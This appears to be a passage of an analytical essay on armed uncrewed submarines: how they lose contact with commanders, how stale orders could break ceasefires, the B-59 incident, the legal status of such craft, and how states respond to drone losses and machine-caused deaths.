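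Sound travels much farther than radio in the sea. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives the approximate data rates in this table, and the delays are based on a sound speed of 1,500 metres a second.

| Distance | Data rate (kilobits per second) | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 km | Up to 100 | Up to 0.7 seconds |
| 1 to 5 km | About 20 | 0.7 to 3.3 seconds |
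| 5 to 100 km | About 10 | 3.3 to 67 seconds |
| 100 km or more | 1 or less | 67 seconds or more |

Even the slowest of these links could carry more data than a VLF broadcast, and the vehicle could reply. Real links are less dependable than the table suggests. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the overlapping echoes and bending paths that confuse sonar also garble messages. Light can carry over a gigabit per second across 100 metres in ideal conditions, but it reaches only 10 to 20 metres in typical ocean water.

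An acoustic link to headquarters also needs a buoy or ship within range to turn radio into sound. *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026) notes that engineers have done almost no systematic study of how well this conversion works in real sea states. In a disputed strait, the other country could remove the buoy, and its hydrophones would pick up every message. Engineers are working on acoustic signals that are harder to detect, a need Strachan describes in *Chirps, Clicks, and Neural Nets*, but no public evidence shows that a navy can rely on them to send orders to a distant armed vehicle.

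### The price of asking for orders

A vehicle can avoid these limits by raising a mast, but radar may then detect the mast, and an aircraft crew may see the mast's wake. Transmitting is riskier, because anyone who receives the signal at two places can locate its source. In the autumn of 1962, American listening posts tracked Soviet submarines by their radio messages, which the submarines compressed into short bursts. The Americans could not decipher the bursts but could locate their source, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents.

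Crewed submarines sometimes leave their patrol area before transmitting, according to the Naval Submarine League. A slow uncrewed vehicle would lose much of its patrol doing this. Furgolle adds that masts, buoys and towed antennas are poorly suited to small vehicles, though a vehicle as large as Ghost Shark has room for masts.

An autonomous submarine exposes itself much less by listening than by transmitting. To learn of a ceasefire, it only has to come close enough to the surface to receive a broadcast. Commanders therefore choose before the patrol how often it comes up, and they can require it to listen just before it fires.

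### When an enemy jams an aircraft

An aircraft loses its radio link when it flies out of range or when someone jams the link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. It may recover the link by climbing, turning away or changing frequency. Even if it doesn't, it has to land within hours, whereas a submarine may stay out for weeks.

Software can also detect a problem much sooner in an aircraft than in a submerged vehicle. An aircraft's working control link carries data continuously, so the software can detect a break of a few seconds and start a lost-link routine. Typically, the aircraft flies to a preset point, circles while it tries to reconnect, and then returns home. A submerged vehicle normally receives nothing for hours at a time, so its software cannot distinguish routine silence from silence that follows defeat in a war. It can only track the time since the last message.

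Lost-link routines can fail too. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link over Maryland and flew into restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault that had kept the helicopter from following its routine. An enemy who jams the control link may also jam satellite navigation, and the aircraft may then be unable to navigate back to base.

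Contact can also end because the controlling ship sinks. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises this case. The US Navy first deployed an uncrewed surface vessel alongside a carrier strike group in October 2026 and has not disclosed what the vessel carries.

In a 2012 directive, the U.S. Department of Defense prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft from picking targets after losing communications that no authorised operator had already selected. The rule still allows the craft to attack a target that an operator chose before the link failed, even if the operator has since changed their mind.

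### Monday's orders on Friday

Crewed submarines have attacked after hostilities were supposed to end. On 4 May 1945 Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered German submarines to cease hostilities. Three days later *U-2336* sank two merchant ships off Scotland, and its captain said he had never received the order. The attack did not affect the surrender because Germany was already defeated, but a similar attack would more easily wreck a ceasefire between two undefeated states.

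Suppose the two countries in the strait are already fighting at sea. An uncrewed submarine sails on Monday with permission to attack hostile submarines in its patrol area until Saturday evening. It receives its last message from headquarters at 20:00 on Monday. At noon on Wednesday the governments agree on a ceasefire that begins at midnight. Headquarters repeatedly broadcasts the order to stop, but the vehicle is 100 metres down and doesn't receive it. At 09:00 on Friday, 33 hours into the ceasefire and 85 hours after the vehicle's last contact with headquarters, a hostile submarine crosses the area on its way home and the vehicle identifies it correctly.

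What happens next depends on the default that commanders chose for an order more than 24 hours old.

| Time | Carry on | Hold fire | Return home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 20:00 | Keeps hunting | Locks its torpedoes and stays | Locks its torpedoes and leaves |
| Thursday 00:00, ceasefire begins | Still hunting | In the area, unable to fire | About 260 km away, at 5 knots |
| Friday 09:00 | Sinks the submarine | Lets it pass | Is not there |
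| Cost if the war had gone on | None | No attacks after Tuesday evening | No attacks, and no patrol until it sails back |

If the vehicle carries on with its mission, the navy gets the most use from it, but the ceasefire collapses. Holding fire preserves the ceasefire, but the other side may find an armed vehicle in waters it expected to be empty and conclude that its enemy is cheating. Returning home avoids that problem, although the vehicle may cross busy shipping lanes or lead a follower back to its base. Returning is only safe if the vehicle locks its weapons first, because otherwise it could still use its earlier permission to fire in new waters.

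An age limit also lets a government guarantee when its vehicles will be harmless. If every vehicle stops 24 hours after its last order, all of them will be harmless a day after the government stops renewing orders. The ceasefire in the example starts only 12 hours after the agreement, so a vehicle whose orders were renewed on Wednesday morning could still break it on Thursday. The Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States, allowed for the time it took news to reach sailing ships. It set different dates for the end of lawful captures at sea, from 12 days after ratification near the American coast to 120 days in the most distant waters.

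The right time limit depends on how often political decisions change. Suppose decisions that would cancel the order arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per day. The chance that an order *t* days old is out of date is then 1 − e^(−λ*t*). In a settled war with one such decision every 30 days on average, the chance is about 3% after 24 hours and 11% after 85 hours. In a crisis with one every two days on average, it is about 20% after 11 hours, the time that passed in the original accident, and 39% after 24 hours. These rates are invented, but they show why a limit that works well in a long war may be much too long in the week before a war starts.

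Militaries object that an enemy could disarm a vehicle by cutting off its communications. This objection is fair in a war, when a navy may reasonably rely on an older order, but it is much weaker in peacetime, when the navy would lose only a few days of patrolling.

### Silence as a reason to fire

A government that fears a sudden attack on its leaders may treat silence as evidence of one. On its own, silence is very weak evidence. Suppose faults cut off headquarters for four hours once in 100 patrols, and an attack destroys it once in 100,000. Even if an attack always causes silence, a vehicle that inferred an attack from four hours of silence would be right only about once in 1,000 times. The two best-known plans for the loss of national command both add other checks and leave the launch to people.

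In Britain, a new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the four submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles. Each letter is kept in a safe aboard, and the commander is to open it only if an attack has apparently destroyed the government, including anyone chosen to decide in the prime minister's place. By most accounts, the letter may tell the commander to retaliate, hold back, use his own judgement or put the submarine under an ally's command. The full list of checks a commander must make before opening the letter is secret. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air, which would be a sensible check because the station does not depend on naval transmitters.

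These letters of last resort may be more out of date than any other orders, since a prime minister could have written them years before. But a person has to decide what the loss of contact means, read the letter and judge how it applies, and other crew members have to take part in a launch.

The Soviet Perimeter system automated more of the sequence. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), it stayed inactive until someone switched it on, then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to watch for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was dead, the system passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. *'Skynet' Revisited* (Klare, 2020) gives a similar account, in which launch officers could retaliate without further instructions. It adds that,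 according to Russian media, the system still exists and uses some form of AI. Neither account establishes what the officers had to verify before they launched.

A broken cable in Moscow would therefore not have been enough to trigger Perimeter. But the conditions for triggering it were not fully independent. Leaders would be most likely to switch it on in a crisis, when communications are also under strain, and an accidental nuclear explosion might both set off the sensors and cut the link. The officers in the bunker were the last safeguard against a false alarm, though they would have had very little information for judging whether the system was wrong.

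Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to guarantee retaliation even if their governments were destroyed. The case for letting an uncrewed submarine fire conventional torpedoes after losing contact with headquarters is much weaker, because if it holds fire, the country loses only one attack.

### Why leaders might give up control

Leaders may still see an advantage in a weapon they cannot stop. The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling compared a nuclear standoff to two drivers heading at each other, where one can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation gives leaders the same advantage in three experiments whose hypotheses they registered in advance.

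Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO does so. In one treatment Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other an AI system launches automatically when Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The second experiment dropped a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The members of parliament (MPs) in the third experiment saw both treatments in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controlled.

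| Sample | Belief that Russia would launch if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to cross the line | Expected chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower (20% strongly opposed, against 10.9%) | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 UK MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

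The MPs put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39% under either threat, yet they were more willing to back down from the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought retreat would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence is only suggestive. Respondents answered a survey with no lives at stake, and the scenario told them that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat. A real government would have to convince its rival that the system existed, and it would have strong reason to bluff, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) concede in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. The experiments also did not test conventional weapons. But if automated threats do work, some leaders will have a reason to choose a system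 that nobody can call off. Such a system gives them leverage only if the other side knows about it. The owners of the submarine in the strait had kept its release conditions secret, so they risked an accident without gaining any leverage.

### B-59

The Cuban missile crisis provides the hardest case for any rule about lost contact. On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive, the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. On 24 October the US Navy issued a procedure under which its ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges to signal a submarine to surface. The State Department passed this to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders later said they never received it.

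Three days later American ships and aircraft cornered one of the submarines, B-59. The best-known account is the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, by the head of the submarine's radio intercept team. B-59 was submerged with its batteries almost flat. Most compartments were at 45 to 50 degrees, and officers were fainting from the bad air. Charges had been exploding beside the hull for hours. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff and shouted that the war might already have started. He ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. After consulting the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, he decided to surface.

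Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave a different account, which the National Security Archive (2022) published with Arkhipov's only known public talk on the incident. In Ketov's version, B-59 had already surfaced, at night. Savitsky climbed to the conning tower and met searchlights, low-flying aircraft and cannon fire. He thought the submarine was under attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

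Ketov was not aboard, and Orlov did not witness the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, and in his talk he described the lights and the gunfire but avoided the subject of a nuclear launch. Peace News, a British campaigning paper, argues that the accounts of two other officers fit Orlov's, in which the order was given underwater, and that Savitsky needed the consent of two senior colleagues to fire. It is unclear how close B-59 came to launching, but the accounts agree that the captain was out of touch with Moscow and considered using the torpedo but did not.

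A preset list of firing conditions might have led to a better or worse decision than Savitsky's, depending on its wording. If engineers had turned the oral instructions into a requirement that water be entering through a hole in the hull, the list would have prevented firing, because the charges never broke the hull. If the list had instead defined an attack as repeated explosions nearby, with enemy warships overhead and no contact with Moscow, every condition would have been met in Orlov's version of events. No list loaded before the voyage could have included the American signal, because the US Navy announced it more than three weeks after the submarines sailed.

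The episode partly supports both sides of the argument over machines. Heat, exhaustion and foul air seem to have pushed Savitsky towards firing, and none of them would affect software. But if Ketov is right, the crisis passed because a second person, Arkhipov, interpreted the same lights and guns differently, which software that only checks fixed conditions could not do. A navy could still program an uncrewed submarine to surface and signal to its pursuers, as B-59 eventually did, if it were prepared to let them capture the vehicle.

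## How states read acts by and against uncrewed craft

On B-59, by Ketov's account, Savitsky took the searchlights and gunfire for an attack, but Arkhipov thought they were a signal. Rules of engagement leave this kind of judgement to commanders and distinguish hostile acts from hostile intent. In the American standing rules, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has chosen to protect. The term also covers force that directly stops American forces from carrying out their mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these, and "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. A commander who sees either may respond with necessary and proportionate force.

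Commanders respond to a hostile act after it has happened, but they must infer hostile intent from behaviour, such as a ship ignoring warnings or an aircraft locking its fire-control radar on a target. This is harder with uncrewed craft because nobody aboard can answer the radio, and a vehicle that keeps closing on a warship may be attacking, following a survey route or drifting with a failed computer.

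### Whether a machine may defend itself

Suppose six sailors in a small boat throw a net over an American uncrewed submarine. This could be a hostile act under the American definition, because it uses force against military property and stops the submarine's mission, but that doesn't mean the submarine is allowed to kill the sailors.

If a navy never defended its uncrewed vehicles, a rival could seize them at little risk, along with their sonar recordings, software and perhaps torpedoes. American officials seem to expect that someone will want to fire to protect one, since the Pentagon's directive exempts from senior review some operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels. But nobody is aboard the vehicle, and it may be able to dive, leave, erase its memory or flood itself. Killing the people seizing it is hard to call necessary until those options have failed, and hard to call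 proportionate even then. The case for firing is stronger if the captors could use the vehicle's weapons or if the seizure begins a wider attack.

Much also depends on whether a person or the vehicle itself decides how to respond. A person watching through a camera can tell a boarding party from fishermen trying to free their gear. A submerged vehicle acting alone would need a preset condition for releasing a weapon during an attempted seizure, and a trawl net that snagged it by accident might produce much the same jolts and noise. No navy is publicly known to have said what its uncrewed submarines may do when someone tries to take them.

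### Warship, equipment or debris

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries that state's external marks, has a commissioned officer in command, and has a crew under military discipline. An uncrewed submarine can carry the marks, and an officer ashore can command it, but the crew requirement is harder to meet. Some lawyers count remote operators as the crew, while others think the drafters meant people aboard. Even the first reading is hard to apply to a vehicle that spends weeks out of contact.

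Under the convention, ships that a state owns or operates and uses only for government, non-commercial purposes have the same immunity from other states' jurisdiction as warships. The US Navy's legal handbook includes uncrewed vessels used this way. The vehicle must still be a ship, a term the convention does not define. Ghost Shark, which is about the size of a bus, probably qualifies, but a two-metre glider might not.

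Warship status matters more when a vehicle attacks. Under the traditional law of naval warfare, only warships may exercise belligerent rights, including the right to attack enemy vessels. If an uncrewed submarine isn't a warship, its owner may have to argue that the vehicle is a weapon, like a very long-range torpedo, and that the unit controlling it made the attack.

The rules on submerged passage are clearer in a state's territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from its coast. "Submarines and other underwater vehicles" must travel on the surface there and show their flag, and that wording plainly covers uncrewed ones. In straits used for international navigation, ships have a right of transit in their normal mode, which naval powers take to mean that submarines may stay submerged. But the convention grants this right to ships and aircraft, so a vehicle that is neither may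 not have it. The right is also disputed in the Strait of Hormuz, since neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the convention and Iran denies that countries outside it have the right of transit.

China and the United States described the same underwater glider differently in December 2016. A Chinese navy ship took the American craft from the sea about 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines, while the crew of the *Bowditch*, the survey ship that had launched it, was trying to recover it. The crew asked for it back by radio. The Pentagon called the glider a sovereign immune vessel, which would make taking it a breach of international law. China's defence ministry called it an unidentified device that Chinese sailors had removed to protect passing ships. The United States protested, and China returned the glider five days after taking it.

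### Seven teams and a downed aircraft

The glider was unarmed, cost about $150,000 and had nobody aboard, so the mild American response is not surprising. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested more systematically whether officers react less to losing a machine than to losing a crew. Lin-Greenberg, an MIT political scientist, randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams of three to five. The teams met at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017, according to an earlier article, *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019).

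Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, Dakastan, an American ally, has a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12, a crewed aircraft, and that all four people aboard had died. Everything else was the same. The teams had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander, while note-takers recorded what they said.

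| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to recover remains or wreckage by force | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

All four teams that lost a drone responded. One moved its flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another threatened sanctions, gave future drones a fighter escort and warned that it would use force next time. The other two either protested and raised their alert level or flew a show of force near the border. The teams joked about the loss, and one agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator".

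An army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Teams that had lost a crew still tried to limit the damage. On one, a cyber operations officer argued for moving forces into position first and using force only if Katunia's behaviour did not change. The others overruled him but planned to attack only one missile site, from friendly airspace.

There were only seven teams, but all three with a dead crew recommended strikes and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly those three is 1 in 35, or about 3%.

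The wargames could not separate the effect of having no crew from the effect of having no deaths, because everyone aboard the crewed aircraft died. In a follow-up survey, 158 American officers each read about the loss of either a drone or a crewed aircraft whose pilot was killed, captured or rescued. They chose from five responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a show of force or a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of the drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Officers therefore seem to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious in itself.

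All the participants were American military personnel, but civilian leaders, who have voters to consider, would make the final decision. The Predator was also old and, at about $4 million, cheap. One participant said the United States could send in special forces or bomb the wreckage if it lost an extremely sensitive aircraft. An uncrewed submarine with a new sonar and secret software might be that sensitive. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken after repeated losses, and to weaken sooner in states with small fleets.

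### Shootdowns and captures

The real cases mostly agree with the wargames. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents compare well because they involved the same countries in the same place. But Russia had denied losing a drone, and a government can hardly retaliate for a loss it denies. It could hardly deny losing the jet, since one of the two airmen had died and the other described the attack on television.

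On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone worth about $130 million near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. US officials planned airstrikes in response even though the drone had no crew, and President Trump approved them. He then called them off, saying that about 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed drone. He also said it "would have made a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

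States do not always retaliate when a crew is killed. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft and killed all 31 people aboard. The United States mobilised a large force, but President Nixon never ordered a strike. Lin-Greenberg contrasts the mobilisation with drone losses that drew little response.

Iran's reported captures in 2026 are the closest cases to the submarine in the strait. On 8 September the Revolutionary Guards announced that they had trapped an American uncrewed submarine at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. State media identified it as a Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre vehicle made by Anduril. *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (Ali and Brock, 2026) reports that the Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied the capture. A spokesperson said that an older-model drone surveying the region's waters had "malfunctioned more than a day ago"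 and had collected no sensitive data.

The Guards claimed another capture on 27 September. Press TV's *IRGC captures second US underwater drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes it as a REMUS 600 that Iranian forces took in a combined intelligence and electronic warfare operation. The American command for the region denied the claim and said it had "positive control of all of our operational drone assets" (quoted in Stephen N R, *Iran claims US underwater drone seizure*, 2026). The word "operational" may exclude a vehicle that had already stopped working.

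The United States is not known to have retaliated for either vehicle, but this is weak evidence of restraint. The two countries had been at war since February, and American forces had launched a new barrage of strikes around the strait a week before the first announcement, so nobody could distinguish a reprisal for a lost drone from the other strikes. The 2016 glider incident and the 2019 shootdown are better tests because the countries involved were not openly fighting each other at the time.

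### Why people shoot at drones more readily

If nobody retaliates for a lost drone, shooting one down is less risky. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) accepts that drones make confrontations more frequent but argues that they also make confrontations less likely to escalate. In one of the book's surveys, officers were five times more likely to shoot down an uncrewed Iranian-made Shahed 129 than an equally threatening crewed Su-25 attack jet, as Alnajar notes in a review. NATO countries have behaved similarly. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that they typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their airspace. When three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not fire.

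The threshold formula *F*/(*F* + *M*) gives the same result. If a captain counts only lives, *F* is zero because destroying a harmless uncrewed vehicle kills no one, so he should fire on the faintest suspicion. That is reasonable for the captain, but the vehicle's owner may lose many harmless craft, and may respond by arming the next ones or sending a crewed escort.

### When the machine does the killing

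In all these incidents, the government deciding whether to retaliate had lost an aircraft or a vehicle. In the strait scenario, the torpedo kills people on a survey ship, and their government decides whether to retaliate. The wargame teams in the most similar position were the three that had lost a crew, and all three chose to strike.

*The Remote Revolution* also argues that a drone attack offends the target state's honour less than an attack by a crewed aircraft, and so provokes a milder response. This could reduce the danger after a false release. But the book's main cases are American and Israeli drone operations, in which people usually chose the targets and governments could keep the attacks limited. An attack by a machine that chose the wrong ship by itself is a different kind of offence. MIT News quotes Lin-Greenberg listing greater autonomy among the unanswered questions.

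The closest experiment suggests the opposite. In *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) surveyed American national security experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon kills American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more justified when the weapon used AI than when only human operators were involved. Lin-Greenberg told Shulman, who profiled him for MIT, that the experts may have been angry at the rival for delegating a life-or-death decision to a machine. If so, a rival that blamed the machine would be admitting to the very thing that angered them.

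Studies of the general public seem to conflict on this, partly because they ask about different things:

- Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes experiments in which people judged the same accident as the work of a person or a machine. They were less forgiving of the machine, especially when someone was physically hurt.
- *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) summarises earlier research as finding that people blame AI systems less than humans, though more than simple machines such as vending machines. People also blame a machine more if it seems highly autonomous than if someone supervises it.
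- Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments on a representative sample of Americans. The more autonomous the system, the less respondents blamed its military operator for a mistake that killed civilians.

People can blame the operator less without blaming the government less. Officials who sent a machine out without an operator have a weaker excuse for its shots than an operator who had no control over them. A foreign public that cannot punish software may well direct its anger at those officials, although none of these three studies tested that. Most of the experiments also come from the United States, and *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that research on attitudes to such weapons has relied almost entirely on American respondents and often on scenarios with terrorist targets. Evidence from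 Chinese, Iranian or Philippine officials would be more useful here but much harder to get.

### "It malfunctioned"

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg told their respondents that the deaths were an accident. A real government would have to work out who attacked and whether they meant to before deciding whether an accident was forgivable.

Even identifying the attacker can take weeks. When a torpedo sank the South Korean corvette *Cheonan* in March 2010, killing 46 sailors, investigators needed almost two months and torpedo parts dredged from the seabed to conclude that North Korea was responsible, which North Korea still denies. Torpedo fragments can identify a weapon's maker, but several navies use the Mk 48 that Excalibur fired, and fragments cannot show whether a person ordered the launch. The vehicle's logs would contain that evidence, but the vehicle might still be submerged and out of contact.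 If a government sank it in response, the logs would sink with it.

Governments have forgiven deadly mistakes. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Iraq apologised and said the pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian ship. The United States accepted the explanation, although Iraq never let American investigators question the pilot. Iraq later paid about $27 million in compensation. The *Stark* case is a better guide than any downed drone to how a state would react to the sinking of a survey ship, and it is fairly reassuring. But the United States favoured Iraq in its war with Iran and could see no reason for Iraq to attack on purpose, whereas two countries that both claim a strait would each see a motive for the other to do so.

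India has itself used malfunction as an excuse. On 9 March 2022 it accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which flew about 124 km into Pakistan. Two days later the Indian government blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three officers for not following procedure, so the first explanation was incomplete at best. Pakistan protested and asked for a joint inquiry but did not retaliate. The missile had killed nobody and hit no military target.

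A claim of malfunction is weak evidence of an accident because a government that attacked on purpose would also make it. Suppose the victim's government is 90% sure that the sinking was deliberate, as in the crisis column of the invented risk calculation. If guilty and innocent governments are equally likely to claim a malfunction, the claim should not change that figure. Now suppose the owner recalls all its vehicles and hands over the logs, and that 60% of innocent governments would do this but only 10% of guilty ones. The odds of a deliberate attack fall from 9 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%. Starting from 50%, as in the calm column, the probability would fall to about 14%. The same response would therefore leave the victim far less suspicious in calm conditions. It would also be harder for the owner to make in a crisis, because recalling every vehicle would leave the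 strait unwatched.

Governments also weaken the malfunction excuse by using it to save face. The Pentagon's statement that its drone in Hormuz had malfunctioned may well be true, but it also denied Iran a victory. In Schwartz and Horowitz's nuclear experiments, the British public expected machines to make mistakes. People with that expectation may readily believe that a malfunction occurred and still think the government should not have deployed a machine so likely to malfunction.

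International law does not settle whether a state is excused when its uncrewed craft attacks by mistake. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, asks whether a state breaks the UN Charter's ban on force when its AI system attacks something the state did not intend. In one scenario, a drone with faulty facial recognition kills a civilian in another country. In another, someone changes how a civilian object looks so that an AI system mistakes it for a military one. Buchan explains that lawyers have paid little attention to intention until now because a state that uses a conventional weapon normally means to.

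The victim's right to fire back is a separate matter. In 2003 the International Court of Justice, ruling on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, said that the mining of a single military vessel might be enough to justify self-defence. It also considered whether the earlier attacks on shipping had been aimed specifically at the United States. An owner could cite the second point to argue that hitting a misidentified target is not an armed attack. The victim could reply that more vehicles with the same software are still in the strait and may fire again, so force against them is necessary whatever the owner intended.

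### Milder incidents, and more of them

Fewer reprisals for each loss would reduce the danger if nothing else changed, but leaders are likely to send craft out more often and to riskier places when no crew is at risk. Schleusener quotes Lin-Greenberg's own warning that lower risks "can lower the threshold for dispatching forces" and create a moral hazard, in which people take more risks because they are protected from the consequences. Alnajar objects that *The Remote Revolution* never combines the two effects, so it explains single encounters better than whole conflicts.

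Suppose a navy replaces its crewed patrols with three times as many uncrewed ones, and its rival is five times as likely to attack each craft, as in the survey about the Shahed. The navy would then lose 15 times as many craft. The total number of serious reprisals would fall only if the chance of one after each loss fell by more than a factor of 15. The wargames suggest a large drop, but seven teams are too few to distinguish a factor of 15 from a factor of 5.

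When uncrewed craft attack, the people on the other side are as vulnerable as before, so nothing offsets the larger number of encounters. In the calculation with invented figures, three times as many encounters would raise the annual risk of war in calm conditions from 0.15% to about 0.45%. If officials are angrier about a machine's mistake than a person's, the chance of retaliation would also be higher.

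### The South China Sea

China claims most of the South China Sea, and five other governments claim parts of it. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal rejected the legal basis of China's broadest claim, and China rejected the ruling. Navies therefore disagree about whether a vehicle is in a territorial sea and, if so, whose. The United States holds that an artificial island built on a reef that was naturally underwater at high tide has no territorial sea. On that view, an American uncrewed submarine five nautical miles from the Chinese base on Mischief Reef may stay submerged, but China would regard it as an intruder. Years before the present fleets existed, a UN research institute identified contested seas as a likely place for trouble with such craft, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous Underwater Robots Could Cause Deadly Accidents, Warns UN Think Tank*.

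China learned in 2016 that it could seize an uncrewed American vehicle with almost no consequences. If it seized more, Washington would probably protest again, and each incident would remain minor. The danger would grow if the losses persuaded the US Navy to let its vehicles resist. A vehicle programmed to prevent theft might then kill the next boat crew that tried to take it. Agreements on incidents at sea would not help much if they assumed that someone aboard each vessel could answer a call.

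The Philippines has come closest to publicly stating its threshold. In May 2024 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said that if a "willful act" killed a Filipino, it would be "very, very close" to an act of war. The Philippines' 1951 treaty with the United States covers armed attacks on either country's forces, public vessels or aircraft in the Pacific. The treaty doesn't specify whether a public vessel needs a crew, so the loss of an uncrewed Philippine boat could cause a dispute between the allies as well as with China.

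The Philippine government's reading of an incident can also change within days. On 17 June 2024 Chinese coast guard personnel with knives and axes confronted a Philippine navy resupply mission at Second Thomas Shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. A senior Philippine official first said it was probably a misunderstanding or an accident. Three days later the defence secretary called it a deliberate act, though the government still declined to call it an armed attack. Sailors had filmed the confrontation at close range. If a Chinese autonomous submarine sank a Philippine ship by mistake, there might be no film, and the government would have to decide whether the act was deliberate before anyone had recovered the vehicle.

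## When automated systems react to one another

Philippine officials took days to decide to call the clash at Second Thomas Shoal deliberate. A navy's weapons that return fire automatically could do so before any official had heard of the first shot, and the other side's weapons could then fire back. A flash war is fighting that escalates through such automated reactions faster than people can understand or stop it. Nobody has seen one, so people who warn of flash wars rely mainly on an analogy with financial markets and on a few wargames.

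### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 the main American share indices fell and recovered in less than half an hour. At the low point they had lost almost $1 trillion of market value, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). American regulators traced the fall to one large sale of E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. A fund had set a program to sell 75,000 of them at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

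High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and sold them within seconds, often to one another. This increased trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's rule was sensible on an ordinary day, when heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers, but it did not take price into account.

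The Chicago exchange then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but a sinking could not be undone. American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, over fake orders that they said had helped push the price down, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. The trading programs may therefore have reacted partly to deliberate deception, which might also mislead a sonar classifier.

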